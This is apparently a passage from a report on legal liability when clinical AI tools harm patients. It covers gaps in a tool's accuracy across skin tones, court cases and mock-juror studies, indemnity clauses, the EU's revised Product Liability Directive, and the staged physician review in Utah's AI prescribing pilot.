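With the last tool, the gap injures many patients, but none of them could prove by this method alone that it caused their injury. Small samples add to the problem, because DeepDerm's results are uncertain enough that the true share could be below 30%. The calculation also assumes that equal performance was achievable, which the developer would dispute.

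A patient needs subgroup results to attempt this argument. If nobody tested the tool by subgroup, the patient must ask the court to order access to the software, then pay experts to test it. A developer that never measured performance on dark skin may therefore be harder to sue than one that measured it and published a poor result. To correct this, courts could presume that an untested tool contributed to the missed diagnosis unless the developer proves otherwise.

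### What courts have decided so far

Few existing judgments involve AI, so *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) draws on more than 800 tort cases about AI and conventional software, inside and outside health care, according to Stanford Medicine. The health care cases fell into three types. In the first, patients blamed faulty software used to manage care, such as drug-ordering systems. In the second, doctors had relied on software when making a decision. The third involved software inside devices such as surgical robots.

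Patients often struggled to identify a specific defect, and courts have hesitated to treat software as a product. Mello and Guha call the signals from case law "somewhat faint". They recommend that hospitals judge each tool by how likely it is to make errors, whether a person would catch them in time, how serious the harm would be, and how likely a court is to award compensation. In Stanford HAI's *Liability Risk Healthcare AI* (2024), the same team warns against excessive caution, because older decision support tools prevented injuries and lawsuits, and refusing to adopt a useful tool could eventually look harmful too.

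In an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim. If other states adopted this reasoning, one sentence in a contract the patient never saw could defeat a similar claim. That would be a poor rule when the doctor cannot detect the tool's errors.

Other decisions favor patients more. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that the confusing design of a hospital ordering system had contributed to a patient's brain injury. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed after a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told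 Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do. For clinical tools, this is still mostly a prediction. The Florida case involved a consumer chatbot with no doctor between the software and the user, so a developer of hospital software can argue that its own case is different.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who used AI

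Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers settle them by guessing what a jury would do. To test what jurors might decide, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer, in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Some participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI, and others read that an AI tool had either found the abnormality or missed it too. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

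| Missed condition | AI found it | No AI | AI missed it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 73% | 56% | 50% |
| Lung cancer | 79% | 65% | 64% |

A radiologist who overrules a correct AI result is clearly in more legal danger than one who never used AI. If the AI also missed the abnormality, the radiologist is only slightly safer than without AI, and that difference could be due to chance. In the brain bleed case, participants were more lenient toward a radiologist who had rejected the AI's finding if they knew that half of its positive findings were false.

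In an earlier experiment on drug doses (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), about 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who accepted AI advice to give the standard dose more favorably than one who rejected it. When the AI advised an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose brought no similar benefit. Participants in both experiments read short summaries on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate together.

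These results point to a weakness in the AMA's proposal to shield doctors who use a tool as intended. The shield might not protect a doctor who looked at the scan, disagreed with the AI and turned out to be wrong. If agreeing with the AI is safer in court, doctors have a reason to agree, which makes them less useful as an independent check. Any shield should also cover doctors who had documented, reasonable grounds for disagreeing.

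Overall error rates can also mislead a jury when the patient belongs to an under-tested group. A jury that hears only that a skin classifier has an overall sensitivity of 90% may conclude that the doctor was right to trust it, or wrong to overrule it. Neither conclusion is sound if the classifier's sensitivity for the patient's group is unknown.

### Who pays under the contract

A contract between a hospital and a developer cannot normally stop an injured patient from suing either of them, because the patient did not sign it, but it can determine who finally pays. Suppose a court awards a patient $2 million and holds the developer 60% responsible ($1.2 million) and the hospital 40% ($800,000). If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital pays the full $2 million. If the developer has instead agreed to indemnify the hospital, but only up to one year's fees of $150,000,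 the hospital still pays $650,000 of its own share.

The AMA is right to object when a contract clause makes a hospital pay for harm caused by the developer's design choices. The developer chose the training data and can correct the model for every customer, while the hospital can only stop using the tool. Making the hospital pay therefore weakens the developer's financial reason to fix the model.

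Lawyers advise hospitals to negotiate indemnities from AI vendors. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) recommends robust indemnification because inaccurate or biased outputs can lead to missed diagnoses. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* says the clauses should expressly cover claims arising from algorithmic bias or disparate impact, though vendors may resist broad promises. An indemnity from a start-up is worth only what the company can pay, which is a good argument for the AMA's proposal of compulsory insurance. Insurers may ask for test results before setting a price, and they might charge a developer more if it has no subgroup results.

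### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has answered several of these questions in its revised Product Liability Directive, which was adopted in October 2024 and replaces a 1985 law. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. Older products remain under the previous rules.

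The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. An injured person must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts consider its foreseeable use, the relevant safety requirements, its ability to keep learning, and the specific needs of its intended users. The last factor is useful to patients from under-tested groups, although a developer might argue that the "user" is the doctor.

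The rules on evidence address the problem of the missing subgroup test. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Courts must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
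- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

If the melanoma patient lived in Lyon and the developer had launched the classifier in 2027, the patient could ask for the test results by skin tone. If the developer refused, it would face a presumption that the classifier was defective. Truthfully answering that no such results existed would not count as a refusal, but the patient could use that answer to argue that a defect was likely. The AI Act's duty to examine data for bias does not apply to most medical devices until August 2028. Until then, a patient who argues that the developer broke a safety rule would have to show a breach of device law.

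The developer also could not reduce its liability to the patient by pointing to a disclaimer or arguing that the doctor should have caught the error, though it could recover part of the money from others who share responsibility. This is almost the opposite of the Alabama result.

A developer can escape liability if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes this defense. The developer's own ignorance is not enough. Researchers have published on the skin-tone gap since at least 2021, so a developer that never checked for it could hardly use this defense.

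National negligence law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals, except where a hospital counts as the manufacturer. The European Commission proposed a second directive to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims over AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A patient may therefore find it easier to sue the company that built a tool than a hospital that used it without testing it.

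### Whether doctors can answer for what they cannot know

The AMA's position rests on an old principle of moral philosophy that people are responsible only for what they could have known and could have changed. In the melanoma case, this seems to excuse the doctor. A family doctor will not see enough melanomas on dark skin in a career to measure a tool's sensitivity, and so cannot owe patients a bias evaluation that requires this data.

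Doctors still have a smaller duty. They can read the instructions, ask whether anyone has tested the tool on patients like theirs, and examine a lesion properly when the answer is no or unknown. They can also report suspected errors to someone able to count them. The AMA assumes as much in its *AI tool evaluation guide*, which lists questions for physicians to ask vendors. This makes its opposition to the federal anti-discrimination rule harder to justify. The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* objects that physicians could be penalized for relying on tools that prove discriminatory, but the rule asks for "reasonable efforts", which by definition don't include the impossible.

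The principle also needs a limit, or it would reward ignorance. A developer that never recorded skin tone may truly not have known about the gap, but it could have found out and chose not to look. People are responsible for not knowing what they could have learned with reasonable effort, and how much effort is reasonable depends on their resources. By this standard, the developer must do the full evaluation, the hospital must do whatever local check its size allows, and the doctor must ask questions and use clinical judgment.

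The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do. His argument is less persuasive for clinical tools. Although nobody could have predicted that a classifier would misread a particular photograph, anyone could have predicted that a model trained on few examples of dark skin would do worse on dark skin, so the developer is responsible for releasing it without checking.

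The opposite danger is that the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Doctors who sign off on AI output fit this description well. Blaming them may not make patients safer, because the experiments on X-ray reading suggest that over-reliance is largely involuntary, and the threat of a lawsuit deters only what people can control.

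Blame and compensation are separate questions, however. Agyei distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, and the principle about knowledge mainly concerns accountability. It can be fair to make a company pay for harm it did not know about, since it profits from the product, can spread the cost through the product's price and can correct the fault. WHO's idea of collective responsibility regardless of intention or control is hard to accept as a theory of blame, but makes sense as a way to compensate patients.

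The AMA's liability shield is acceptable only if someone other than the doctor must compensate the patient. Compulsory insurance does not guarantee this, because an insurer pays only when the developer is legally liable, and developers have several defenses. The shield may also fail to protect doctors, because it covers only those who use a tool "as intended". Instructions usually state that the tool supports a clinician's judgment and does not replace it, so a vendor could argue that any doctor who relied on a wrong result had misused the product. Legislators should first make developers liable for undisclosed differences in a tool's performance between patient groups, then protect doctors who relied on what the developer told them. Doctors who ignored a warning or an obvious sign of illness should remain liable.

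### Utah's prescribing pilot

Liability becomes harder to divide between doctor and developer as the doctor gradually withdraws. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the pilot's stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

| Patients | What a physician does | What the physician can know and change |
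|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Can stop an error before it reaches the patient |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterward | Can find an error, but perhaps after treatment has begun |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Knows nothing about most individual patients |

Ordinary malpractice law fits the first stage, because a physician who approves an unsuitable prescription has made a medical decision. In the last stage, physicians review only a sample of prescriptions, so a patient whose prescription is outside the sample has no individual practitioner to hold responsible. The reviewing physician should be responsible for checking the sample competently and acting on any pattern in it, but not for a prescription he or she never saw. The company is the natural defendant for the remaining harm.

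Moving between stages seems to call for caution, because serious errors may not appear among the early patients. If the AI makes a serious error for 1 patient in 200, the chance that the first 100 patients include no such error is 0.995^100, or about 61%. After 500 patients it is about 8%. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients accounts for only 10 of the first 100 and 50 of the first 500. If the AI fails 1 in 20 people in that group, the chance that no one in it has been affected is about 60% after the first 100 patients and 8% after 500. Physicians could therefore review every case correctly and still approve a tool that works poorly for that group.

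The case for proceeding is that the stakes are low, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and that some patients would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment or go untreated. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for blood thinners or insulin.

Many physicians oppose the whole approach. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal submitted in March, calls for model legislation declaring that AI will not be used to prescribe in place of a physician. Existing AMA policy requires such tools to work at the direction of the treating physician, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Such supervision protects patients from unsupervised errors and physicians from competition. But the AMA's older policy, that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for failures,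 offers a way to allow pilots like Utah's without leaving patients unprotected.

Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, told Politico in January 2026 that it had bought malpractice insurance covering the AI itself. Before each reduction in physician review, Utah could require similar insurance and the company's written acceptance of liability for prescriptions that no physician checks. It could also require a minimum number of reviewed cases from each patient group, so that a group with only ten patients in the first hundred keeps physician review until enough of its cases have been checked.
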